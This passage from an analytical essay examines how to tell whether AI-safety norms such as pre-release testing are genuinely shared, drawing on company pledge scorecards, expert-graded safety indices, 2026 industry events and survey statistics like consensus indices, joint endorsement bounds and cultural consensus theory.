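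The study leaves open the possibility that codes of ethics help. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups of professionals is about 19 points, so the code could have reduced the share willing to evade the test by as much as 13 points. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested only whether a detailed code adds anything to a general appeal to ethics. It also measured what people said they would do, which may be better than what they would actually do. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies, from other fields, in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

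Knowing about the real Volkswagen scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned it said they would write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But students who follow such news may have been more cautious anyway.

These results are eight years old and concern ordinary software, so they are more useful as a model for a new experiment than as evidence about AI companies. Researchers could show a random half of an AI company's staff its safety policy, show the others a general statement about responsibility, and then ask both groups what they would do about a skipped test.

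### Turning pledges into yes-or-no indicators

Companies also state norms in public, and outsiders can check what they do afterwards. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. The commitment on red-teaming, for example, became three indicators: whether the company had its own staff attack the model to find weaknesses, whether it brought in outside experts, and whether these exercises covered all the risks named in the commitment, such as help with biological weapons.

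Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. A company received 1 if it had published enough evidence that it met the indicator and 0 otherwise. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
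|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin for AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Weight security has two average scores because Wang and colleagues score Palantir 0% on it in one part of the paper and 100% in another.

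Of the scores, those for red-teaming correspond most closely to the norm of testing before release. Seven of the 16 companies had published enough evidence of internal red-teaming, eight of external red-teaming, and only OpenAI and Anthropic of covering all the risks. These shares are far below the 98% of experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues who supported evaluations. But some companies with a score of 0 may not have broken any promise. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, which might have been too weak or too old for the commitment to apply.

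Wang and colleagues also scored companies inconsistently on commitments that had little to do with a company's business. Eight companies made no audio or image models, so they automatically met the four indicators on marks of origin, which added 13 percentage points to their overall scores. But companies that largely don't develop models could still receive 0 for failing to show how they protect model weights. Wang and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend that future commitments be specific to each company or its role in the industry.

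Scoring the indicators required a lot of judgment. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. If both had said "yes" at random 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about 50%, so their agreement was only about halfway between chance and full agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

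### What a company's silence reveals

Wang and colleagues counted missing evidence as failure, but the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. Missing evidence is a real failure only on that commitment's seven indicators, of which OpenAI missed two and Apple six. On the other 23, a company could have done everything it promised and still scored 0, so the scores are lower limits. If the companies' documents are truthful, OpenAI met between 83% and 93% of all 30 indicators, and Apple between 13% and 80%.

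How much a company's silence reveals depends on how likely it would be to publish the evidence if it had complied. Let p be the share of companies that comply and d the chance that a complying company publishes evidence of it. If companies that don't comply publish nothing, the share of silent companies that nevertheless comply is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]

Suppose 60% of companies protect their model weights properly, but only one in five of these explains how, for fear of helping thieves. The formula gives 0.48/0.88, so 55% of the silent companies comply. Now suppose 60% also reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and 95% of these advertise the reward, because outsiders need to know about it for it to work. Only 7% of the silent companies would offer one. Treating silence as failure is therefore reasonable for rewards but badly misleading for security.

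Wang and colleagues defend their rule by saying that the commitments were public and that companies can raise their scores by publishing more. At least one company also met each indicator on weight security, so some disclosure is evidently possible. These are good reasons to ask companies to publish more, but a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word, let alone that its staff reject the norm.

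### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgment instead of yes-or-no scores. For the summer edition, published in July, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. The evidence came from public documents, news reports and a survey that five companies answered, and the institute organised it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F, each in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

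| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. This let them ignore trivial indicators, but two experts who agree on all the facts can still give different grades. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. Even a small disagreement can matter, because OpenAI's score is just below the 2.3 at which a C+ appears to start. If five experts graded each of the six domains, one of them could lift OpenAI to a C+ by changing a single grade from C to B, which would add 1/5 × 1/6, or 0.03, to its overall score. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in its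 tables and a C+ in its text.

The experts also disagreed about what missing evidence meant. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. On model weights, the Future of Life Institute left out security spending because companies rarely disclose it, whereas Wang and colleagues gave companies a 0 if they disclosed nothing.

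The institute's own views influenced what it measured. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, a cause the institute campaigns for. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Two indicators out of 37 can't explain the large differences between companies, but a critic of the campaign might reasonably leave them out.

The findings behind the grades are more useful than the grades for studying a particular norm. For example, the institute reports that OpenAI said external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This timing could satisfy a rule that requires testing before customers can use a model, but not one that also covers use by the company's staff.

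### Staff who hold a norm their employer doesn't follow

Neither scoring system measures what a company's staff believe. A company's practice can depart from its policy even if most of the staff want to follow the policy. At Volkswagen, as McNamara and colleagues recount, software engineers objected to the cheating software but took their concerns to management rather than the authorities. An outsider who judged the engineers' beliefs by the cars would have concluded that they approved of cheating.

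Interviews can reveal such disagreements. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed people who work on AI ethics and governance in industry. These staff had little authority over products and had to persuade the teams that did. They made progress by presenting ethics as a way to comply with regulation or improve the product, which left little room for concerns that did neither. A product team could cooperate for those reasons without sharing the ethics staff's beliefs. Interviews like these help explain how decoupling happens, but they are poor evidence of how common it is.

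Published policies sometimes show who can overrule the staff. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI lets its leadership override its Safety Advisory Group, and xAI has no procedure that connects its evaluation results to release decisions. A release at xAI could therefore go ahead even if every tester believed that a dangerous result ought to stop it. The institute's experts also found that several companies' treatment of whistleblowers was worse than their whistleblowing policies. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing an agreement that prevented a former employee from criticising the company.

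To find out whether staff don't hold a norm or the organisation fails to follow one they do hold, researchers need to ask both testers and executives about the same rule. If 90% of testers and 85% of executives say that a failed test should stop a release, but releases go ahead anyway, competition may be the obstacle. If only 20% of executives say so, most of the people with the power to apply the norm don't hold it.

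### What the events of 2026 reveal about belief

An act is good evidence of a belief only if people without that belief would be unlikely to do it. The size of the sacrifice matters because few people give up much for a rule they don't care about, but even a large sacrifice can have several explanations.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. It replaced the pledge with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors were doing. The change left Anthropic free to continue if its rivals did, but it damaged the company's reputation. One of the index's experts said that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Withdrawing the pledge suggests that people at Anthropic thought it might constrain them, or at least that breaking it later would look worse, because a company that never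 intended to pause could have left the pledge in place until someone tested it.

The change is better evidence of Anthropic's view of pausing alone than of its view of pausing together. In the payoff example from the first section, a developer that expected its rival to skip a test would skip it too, however much it cared about the norm. A company in that position could sincerely want everyone to pause and still refuse to pause first. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. All of them did so on the condition that several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms.

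This is consistent with a conditional preference, but a company that never wanted to pause might say the same thing, because it wouldn't have to do anything until the condition was met. Observers can distinguish the two by whether a company helps to meet the condition. For example, it could let outside inspectors check its training runs before its rivals allow such checks, or say exactly what would trigger a pause. The institute points out that the proposals don't specify what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

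Anthropic paused some of its training that summer, although its pledge no longer required it to. It lost research time while rivals could continue. This is evidence that a company can stop work without a formal promise, but it doesn't show why Anthropic paused. Managers might have thought it wrong to continue, wanted to fix a fault that would have harmed the product anyway, or worried about regulators. The pause is also compatible with the February decision, because a company may be willing to pause part of its training for a while but not to stop everything while its competitors catch up.

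An earlier dispute had a clearer financial cost. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A company that didn't care about those limits would probably have accepted, unless it expected the refusal to win it more business elsewhere. But when interviewers asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the model's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how it had been used. He maintained that the use didn't violate Anthropic's limits because a person had made the final decision.

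In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatures are better evidence of what staff think than anything their employers published, but they don't show what share of staff agree with the letter. If the signatories' companies employ 22,000 people, about 5% of staff signed. The share who agree could then be anything from about 5% to nearly 100%, assuming the signatories were sincere, because non-signers may have disagreed, feared the consequences or never seen the letter.

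Signing was also riskier for some employees than for others. An employee whose managers favour a slowdown risks little, while one whose managers oppose it may lose a promotion. A count of signatures by company would therefore be more informative than the total, especially if it included the number of staff at each one. A signatory who goes back to training models the next day may still be sincere, since she can't slow the industry by herself. To find out whether the letter reflects a norm that guides her choices, researchers would have to ask about something within her power, such as whether she would refuse to approve a release whose tests had been skipped.

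Legal requirements make it harder to infer a company's beliefs from its conduct. Five of the nine companies in the index have published safety frameworks, and several updated theirs as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A company might publish a framework because its managers believe in it or because its lawyers told them to. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a newly released model, Fable 5, on national security grounds. Because Anthropic had to comply, the suspension is not evidence of its own norms.

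### When a ceremonial commitment becomes binding

Defenders of voluntary pledges can argue that they are worth having even if many begin as ceremony. A company may sign a pledge to please a government, but it then needs people to write the policy and run the tests. These people gain a reason to defend the work and a document to cite when a manager wants to skip it. McNamara and colleagues list this among the benefits earlier writers attributed to codes of ethics, which can give employees grounds for refusing to act unethically.

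Pledges also give outsiders a standard to measure companies against. Without the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues would have had to choose their own standards, which companies could have rejected as arbitrary. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an older index that scored technology companies on users' rights. The study found that the index had given campaigners clear, newsworthy information. If embarrassment or competition then leads companies to improve, a pledge can change their conduct even if they didn't mean it when they made it.

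Some evidence of this comes from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed commitments that included developing safety frameworks. Seven of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* were among the original signatories, counting Google for Google DeepMind and Zhipu for Z.ai. By June 2026, five of the seven had published a framework, but Z.ai and Mistral had not, nor had the other two companies in the index, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. This fits the idea that signing leads to action, but nine companies are too few to establish it. Companies that already planned to write a framework also had more reason to sign, and new laws gave some companies a separate reason to publish.

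Commitments can also become weaker over time. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have diluted or abandoned pledges to pause, as Anthropic did. The frameworks became more detailed over the same period, so a company can follow its commitments more closely in its paperwork but less closely in the decisions that require the largest sacrifices. An index that averaged the two might show no change.

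Researchers could test whether ceremonial commitments are becoming practice by scoring the same narrow indicators every year and recording what meeting each one cost the company. A company spends little to publish a framework but loses sales when it holds back a finished model, as Anthropic did when it restricted Claude Mythos. Fear of lawsuits could explain that decision just as well as a safety norm could. The case that companies' commitments had become binding would be much stronger if they kept making such decisions when lawsuits were unlikely and rivals were releasing similar models.

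## Calculating how widely a norm is shared

Surveys usually report the percentage of people who agree with a statement. This percentage can be the same for a group that is nearly united and for one that is deeply divided. It also can't show whether people who accept one part of a norm accept the rest, or whether experts and the public interpret the norm the same way.

### Two companies with 60% agreement

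In this invented example, 100 staff at each of two AI companies rate the statement "a developer ought to test a model before release".

| Answer | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Strongly disagree | 0 | 40 |
| 2 Disagree | 0 | 0 |
| 3 Neutral | 40 | 0 |
| 4 Agree | 60 | 0 |
| 5 Strongly agree | 0 | 60 |

Agreement is 60% at both companies, but a manager who introduced a testing rule would meet little resistance at company A, while two-fifths of the staff at company B would object strongly. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, notes that when people have only two options, consensus is usually measured by the size of the majority. Once they can also be neutral, it becomes unclear what consensus means.

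William Tastle and Mark Wierman devised a formula that takes account of how far apart the answers are:

consensus = 1 + Σ pᵢ log₂(1 − |Xᵢ − μ| / d)

Here pᵢ is the share of people who gave answer i, Xᵢ is the number assigned to that answer, μ is the average answer and d is the width of the scale, which is 5 − 1 = 4. The score is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if half the group picks each end of the scale.

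The average answer at company A is 3.6, so "neutral" is 0.6 from the average and "agree" is 0.4 from it. The score is

1 + 0.4 × log₂(0.85) + 0.6 × log₂(0.90) = 1 − 0.094 − 0.091 = 0.82

At company B the average is 3.4, and the two answers are 2.4 and 1.6 from it:

1 + 0.4 × log₂(0.40) + 0.6 × log₂(0.60) = 1 − 0.529 − 0.442 = 0.03

Tastle and Wierman adapted their formula from Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly things are spread over categories. Entropy alone would not work here because it ignores the order of the categories, as Tastle and Tastle (2006) point out in *Extending the Consensus Measure*. Both companies have an entropy of 0.97 because at each, 40% of staff chose one answer and 60% chose another.

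The consensus score can be equally high whether people support a rule or oppose it. If 60 staff at company A had disagreed with testing and 40 had been neutral, the score would still be 0.82. Tastle and Tastle therefore propose a variant that measures distance from "strongly agree" instead of from the average, and doubles d. Company A then scores 0.72 and company B 0.60. But a company where everyone was neutral would score 0.58, almost the same as company B with its 60 strong supporters, because the variant combines how much people support a rule and how much they differ in a single number. Reporting the consensus score with a typical answer, such as the median, is clearer.

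### When two indices disagree

The political scientist Cees van der Eijk published another measure in 2001. Ruedin explains in *An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt* (2023) that this measure divides the answers into layers, each with the same number of people at every answer it includes. At company A, one layer contains the 40 neutral staff and 40 of those who agree, and the other contains the remaining 20 who agree. Each layer gets a score, and the final figure is the average score, weighted by the number of people in each layer.

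The score of a layer, as the software package agrmt (2023) calculates it, is

A = U × (1 − (S − 1) / (K − 1))

where S is the number of answers that people in the layer gave and K is the number of answers on the scale. U is 1 if those answers are next to each other and lower if there are gaps. To find U, one goes through every set of three answers in order, and counts the sets where people gave both outer answers but not the middle one (g) and those where they gave the middle answer and only one outer one (a). Then

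U = [(K − 2) × a − (K − 1) × g] / [(K − 2) × (a + g)]

A layer with only one answer scores 1, and a layer that includes every answer scores 0.

For company A, the layer of 80 people has U = 1 and scores 0.75, and the layer of 20 scores 1, so the average is 0.80. For company B, the layer of 80 has g = 3 and a = 0, so U is −4/3, the layer scores −1, and the average is −0.60. The measure runs from −1, for a group split between the two extremes, to 1, for a group whose members all give the same answer.

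Both measures rate company A far above company B, but they don't always rank groups in the same order.

| Invented answers from 100 staff | Agree | Tastle and Wierman (0 to 1) | Van der Eijk (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 neutral, 60 agree | 60% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 40 strongly disagree, 60 strongly agree | 60% | 0.03 | −0.60 |
| 50 disagree, 50 agree | 50% | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 10 strongly disagree, 90 strongly agree | 90% | 0.53 | 0.60 |

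Tastle and Wierman's formula gives the evenly divided staff in the third row a higher consensus score than those in the fourth, where 90 of 100 strongly agree, because the ten people at the far end of the scale lower the fourth row's score heavily. Van der Eijk's measure scores the fourth row much higher than the third because most of its staff gave the same answer. Aeppli and Ruedin (2022), in *How to Measure Agreement, Consensus, and Polarization in Ordinal Data*, compared several measures and found that the choice between them can change a study's conclusions. They recommend using more than one and looking at a graph of the answers.

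The number of answers on the scale also matters when comparing polls. If people are spread evenly over all the answers, Tastle and Wierman's formula gives 0.33 on a three-point scale and 0.47 on a seven-point scale, although the documentation for the statistics software Stan gives 0.5 for an even spread. Van der Eijk's measure gives 0 on both scales. For a single question about AI, a pollster can avoid most of these problems by publishing the percentage who gave each answer, which takes one line. An index is more useful for ranking dozens of statements.

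### How many people accept every part

A norm may have several parts, and a person who rejects one part doesn't accept the whole norm. Joint endorsement is the share of people who accept every part of a set of norms. The AI Policy Institute groups three results from its June 2026 poll as "the control consensus". In that poll, 86% of respondents agreed with a guaranteed off switch, 84% with action by Congress on the risk of losing control, and 82% with not building AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control.

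The share who agreed with all three could be anywhere from 52% to 82%. Out of every 100 voters, 14 did not agree with the first statement, 16 with the second and 18 with the third. If these were all different people, 48 voters withheld agreement from at least one statement and only 52 accepted all three. If the 14 and the 16 were all among the 18, then 82 accepted all three. For k statements with support s₁ to sₖ, the limits are

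s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ − (k − 1) ≤ joint endorsement ≤ the smallest s

with a lower limit of zero if the left side is negative.

If voters' answers to the three statements were independent, 59% of voters (0.86 × 0.84 × 0.82) would endorse all three. The true figure is probably higher, because people who want an off switch are likely to favour other controls too, and because agreement bias would affect all three answers.

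Among Republicans, 83%, 82% and 83% agreed with the three statements, so at least 48% must have agreed with all three. That minimum is too low to establish that most Republicans hold the whole set of norms. For Democrats the minimum is 59%. The institute published results for each party and age group but not the combinations of answers that individuals gave. Anyone with the individual responses could find the actual share by counting the people who agreed with all three statements.

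The expert survey by Schuett and colleagues shows how much the limits depend on the length of the list. On each of seven statements, only one of the 51 experts failed to agree, so at least 44 (86%) accepted all seven. Across all 50 statements, agreement averaged 85.2%, so experts failed to agree with about seven statements on average. That average doesn't guarantee that even one expert accepted all 50.

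Long lists also exaggerate disagreement because people make mistakes. If supporters of a norm accidentally give the wrong answer to 3% of statements, nearly 9% of them will appear to reject at least one statement in a list of three, and 78% will in a list of 50. Joint endorsement is therefore best for a short set of rules that only make sense together, such as the three-part rule on testing, withholding and withdrawing a model.

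### Combining experts and the public

A survey might include 1,000 members of the public and 100 experts. If researchers pool all the answers, the result will mostly reflect the public's views, because the public outnumbers the experts ten to one. Two common alternatives are to use the share of people who agree with the norm in whichever group agrees least, or to multiply the two groups' shares. These three methods can each rank a different norm first.

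| Rule for developers | Public | Experts | Pooled share | Lowest share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training larger models | 90% | 40% | **85%** | 40% | 0.36 |
| Test models before release | 70% | 70% | 70% | **70%** | 0.49 |
| Publish all test results | 62% | 95% | 65% | 62% | **0.59** |

The pooled share depends on how many people the researchers surveyed from each group. With 1,000 experts instead of 100, support for stopping training would fall from 85% to 65% and the rule would drop from first place to last, even if each group's opinions stayed the same. Weighting the groups by their real size would fix this, but there are so few experts that their opinions would then hardly affect the result.

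*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process for writing AI policy that ranked proposals by their lowest group share. The paper acknowledges that this ignores the size of the groups and that the least agreeable group dominates the result. It suggests a more flexible rule, in which each group's share has the weight

e^(α(b − a)) × s^β

where a is the group's support, b is the lowest support in any group and s is the group's size. A higher α gives more influence to the groups that agree least, and a higher β gives more to large groups. In a weighted average, an α of 0 and a β of 1 reproduce the pooled share, while a very large α comes close to the lowest share. Researchers who use the formula therefore still have to choose how much each group should count.

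Chance also pulls the lowest share down when there are many small groups. If support is exactly 70% in each of ten populations and a survey samples 30 people from each, the lowest of the ten shares will typically be about 57%.

The online discussion platform Polis uses the product. Its participants write short comments and vote on one another's, and the software sorts them into groups according to how they voted. The Computational Democracy Project explains that Polis estimates each group's support for a comment as

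(number who agreed + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

and then multiplies the estimates. The added numbers keep a few early votes from counting too much. If two people have voted and both agreed, the estimate is 75% rather than 100%. With two groups, the product is the chance that one person picked at random from each would both agree. It falls as the number of groups rises, since 70% support gives 0.49 with two groups but 0.24 with four, so products from discussions with different numbers of groups aren't comparable.

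In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers used the product to choose principles for a language model. Members of the public proposed and voted on statements, and the researchers kept those with the highest products until the list contained 95 different ideas, the same number as in the model's standard set of principles. The lowest product on the list was 0.723, which would correspond to about 85% support in each of two groups. A longer standard set would have lowered the threshold, so 0.723 has no special meaning as a level of agreement.

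The lowest share is the most useful of the three figures for finding out whether experts and the public share a norm, because it can't be high unless both groups support the norm. It would be a poor guide for a legislature because it would give a few thousand experts a veto over everyone else. With only two groups, though, there is rarely a good reason to combine their shares. "The public 62%, experts 95%" is as short as any of the combined figures and more informative.

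### Testing for one shared set of rules

Staff at an AI company may all support "testing before release" but have different rules in mind. Cultural consensus theory, which the anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder published in 1986, provides a way to check for such differences. Researchers ask people many questions about one subject, then examine how often each pair of people gives the same answers. Researchers don't need to know the right answers beforehand.

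The theory assumes that the group has one set of correct answers. Person i knows each answer with probability Dᵢ and otherwise guesses. On a yes-or-no question, two people always match if both know the answer, and match half the time if either is guessing. The share of questions on which they match is therefore

m = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / 2

which means that DᵢDⱼ = 2m − 1.

In an invented example, Ana and Ben match on 74% of questions, Ana and Carl on 78%, and Ben and Carl on 71%. The products of their D's are 0.48, 0.56 and 0.42. Multiplying the two products that include Ana and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of Ana's D. Her D is therefore 0.8, which means she knows 80% of the answers. The same method gives 60% for Ben and 70% for Carl. With more than three people, there are more pairs than D's, so researchers can test whether one D per person explains all the match rates. If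 it does, the answers are consistent with one shared set of rules, and researchers can estimate those rules by giving more weight to people with a high D.

To apply this to testing, researchers could ask 30 questions such as "Does an upgrade to an existing model need a new test?" and "May staff use a model before the tests finish?" The safety and product teams might each have clear rules that differ on half the questions. Members of the same team would match every time, which implies that everyone's D is 1. But members of different teams would match only half the time, which implies that the product of their D's is 0. No set of D's fits both results, so the company doesn't have one shared set of rules.

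In practice the fit is never perfect. Researchers use factor analysis, a method for finding the main patterns in a table of match rates. They usually follow a rule of thumb and accept the idea of a single culture if the largest pattern is at least three times as strong as the next.

The theory was designed for shared knowledge, such as which illnesses are contagious, and it fits norms less well. If researchers asked what companies *ought* to do, an engineer who knows her company's testing rule but thinks it foolish would get a low D, as though she were ignorant of the rule. Asking what her colleagues expect avoids this, but then the results show only whether staff know the rule, not whether they believe in it. Agreement bias can also look like a shared culture when the expected answer is always "yes", so the 50 statements that Schuett and colleagues used are unsuitable for the method. About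 half the questions should have "no" as the likely answer.

Researchers also use "cultural consensus" in a simpler sense. Blair and Lacy (2000), for example, measured it by how concentrated people's answers are on an ordered scale. The indices for companies A and B also measure this concentration.

### Checking that a question works alike in both groups

Experts and the public may also give different answers to a question because they understand it differently. A question has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying opinion tend to give the same answer whichever group they belong to.

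Researchers test this with several questions about the same opinion. For each question and group, they estimate

answer = τ + λ × opinion + error

where τ is the starting level of the answers and λ is how much the answers rise as the underlying opinion becomes more favourable. They first check that the same questions go together in both groups, then that each question has the same λ in both, and then that it has the same τ. Comparing the groups' averages is safe only if all three hold.

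Suppose that λ is 0.8 in both groups, but τ is 2 for the public and 0.5 for experts, because experts take "testing" to mean a month's work by outsiders and hesitate to demand that much. If a member of the public and an expert both have an underlying support for caution of 7 out of 10, the member of the public will answer 7.6 and the expert 6.1. A survey would report a gap of 1.5 points even though both want companies to be equally cautious. Identical averages could just as well hide a real difference.

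This test needs at least a few questions per opinion, and comparisons of AI researchers with the public have mostly relied on one. For instance, O'Donovan and colleagues used a single question to find that similar shares of researchers and the UK public want a rule requiring permission to use training data. A simpler check is to describe three specific procedures, from an afternoon of trial questions to a month of outside testing, and ask both groups which ones satisfy a rule that requires testing. If 70% of the public but only 20% of experts accept the afternoon of questions, the two groups' answers about "testing" aren't comparable, and the survey should name the procedure instead.

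### A profile for one norm

No single percentage covers everything that matters, so researchers can report a profile with a separate entry for each kind of evidence. The table below shows a profile, with invented numbers, for the rule that companies should have outsiders test a model before customers can use it. The experts are research staff at AI companies, and the last three columns describe three groups they might resemble.

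| Entry | Public | Experts: real agreement | Experts: hidden agreement | Experts: ceremony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise support (accept every part of the rule) | 66% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Expected support (average guess about their own group) | 45% | 76% | 40% | 76% |
| Support after a check on sincerity | 63% | 77% | 77% | 74% |
| Support if testing takes six weeks | 58% | 72% | 73% | 30% |
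| Conduct (asked for a delay when a test was missed) | – | 70% | 20% | 30% |

An ordinary poll would find 80% support in all three groups of experts. In the first group, most people support the rule, know that their colleagues do too, accept a realistic delay and act on the rule when they can. We would expect this pattern if the group really shares the norm. It would take a separate test to show whether the rule is also a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

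In the second group, support survives the delay, but people guess that only 40% of their colleagues share it, and few speak up. This suggests hidden agreement, so publishing the survey might change what people do. Researchers should also ask why staff kept quiet, because fear of their managers could also explain the silence, and publishing the survey would not remove that fear.

In the third group, people correctly believe that their colleagues support the rule, but most abandon it when following it would take six weeks. This is ceremonial endorsement, and publishing the survey would achieve little because everybody already knows what their colleagues think. Support hardly falls after the sincerity check because people can sincerely support a rule they have never had to follow. If it had fallen to 40%, some staff would also have been pretending to support the rule.

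The public has no entry for conduct because it has no models to release. The public's expected support is 21 points below its actual support, which might discourage politicians from proposing a law.

A real profile would need a margin of error beside each entry. If the sincerity check were a list experiment with 1,000 staff, its margin would be about 12 points, so the drops from 80% in the third row could all be sampling error. Each percentage may also cover different people. In the first group of experts, 72% accept the delay and 70% acted on the rule, but as few as 42% may have done both. Researchers should therefore put as many of the questions as possible to the same people and report the overlap. When measuring conduct, they should count only staff who knew of a missed test.

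### Whether to use a single score

A profile with five entries for each group is hard to summarize in a headline, and campaigners can quote whichever entry suits them. If researchers committed to one score before collecting data, nobody could choose the most flattering figure afterwards. One score would also make it easier to track a norm from year to year or compare it with other norms. Some decisions require a ranking, as when *Collective Constitutional AI* had to choose which principles to give its model.

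A single score can hide important differences between groups. The five entries average 58% both for the experts with hidden agreement and for those whose support is ceremonial. The first group might start testing if its members learned what their colleagues think, whereas the second would probably start only if a law or a large customer required it. Using the lowest entry instead gives 20% and 30%, which doesn't separate them much better. Any weights would be arbitrary, since nobody can say how many points of conduct are worth one point of sincerity.

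Searching for consensus can also lead people to overlook minority views. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) discusses a project by the think tank Chatham House and the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan, which worried that emphasising consensus would hide the variety of opinions. The project used language models to group related statements by theme instead of selecting the popular ones. vTaiwan's representatives treat such statements as a starting point for in-person negotiations. This approach suits people who are still working out a rule, but it doesn't measure how many people accept an existing one.

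On balance, the profile seems the better choice, at least for claims that experts and the public agree. When there is room for only one number, precise support in the less supportive group is a reasonable choice, as long as it is labelled as support and not as proof of a shared norm.

Any cut-off for calling a norm "shared" is a convention, whether it is 50%, two-thirds or a consensus score of 0.8. A majority in a legislature can pass a law, but nothing similar happens to a norm when its support in a survey rises from 49% to 51%. Researchers can make a cut-off fairer by announcing it in advance and reporting whether a slightly different one would change the conclusion.
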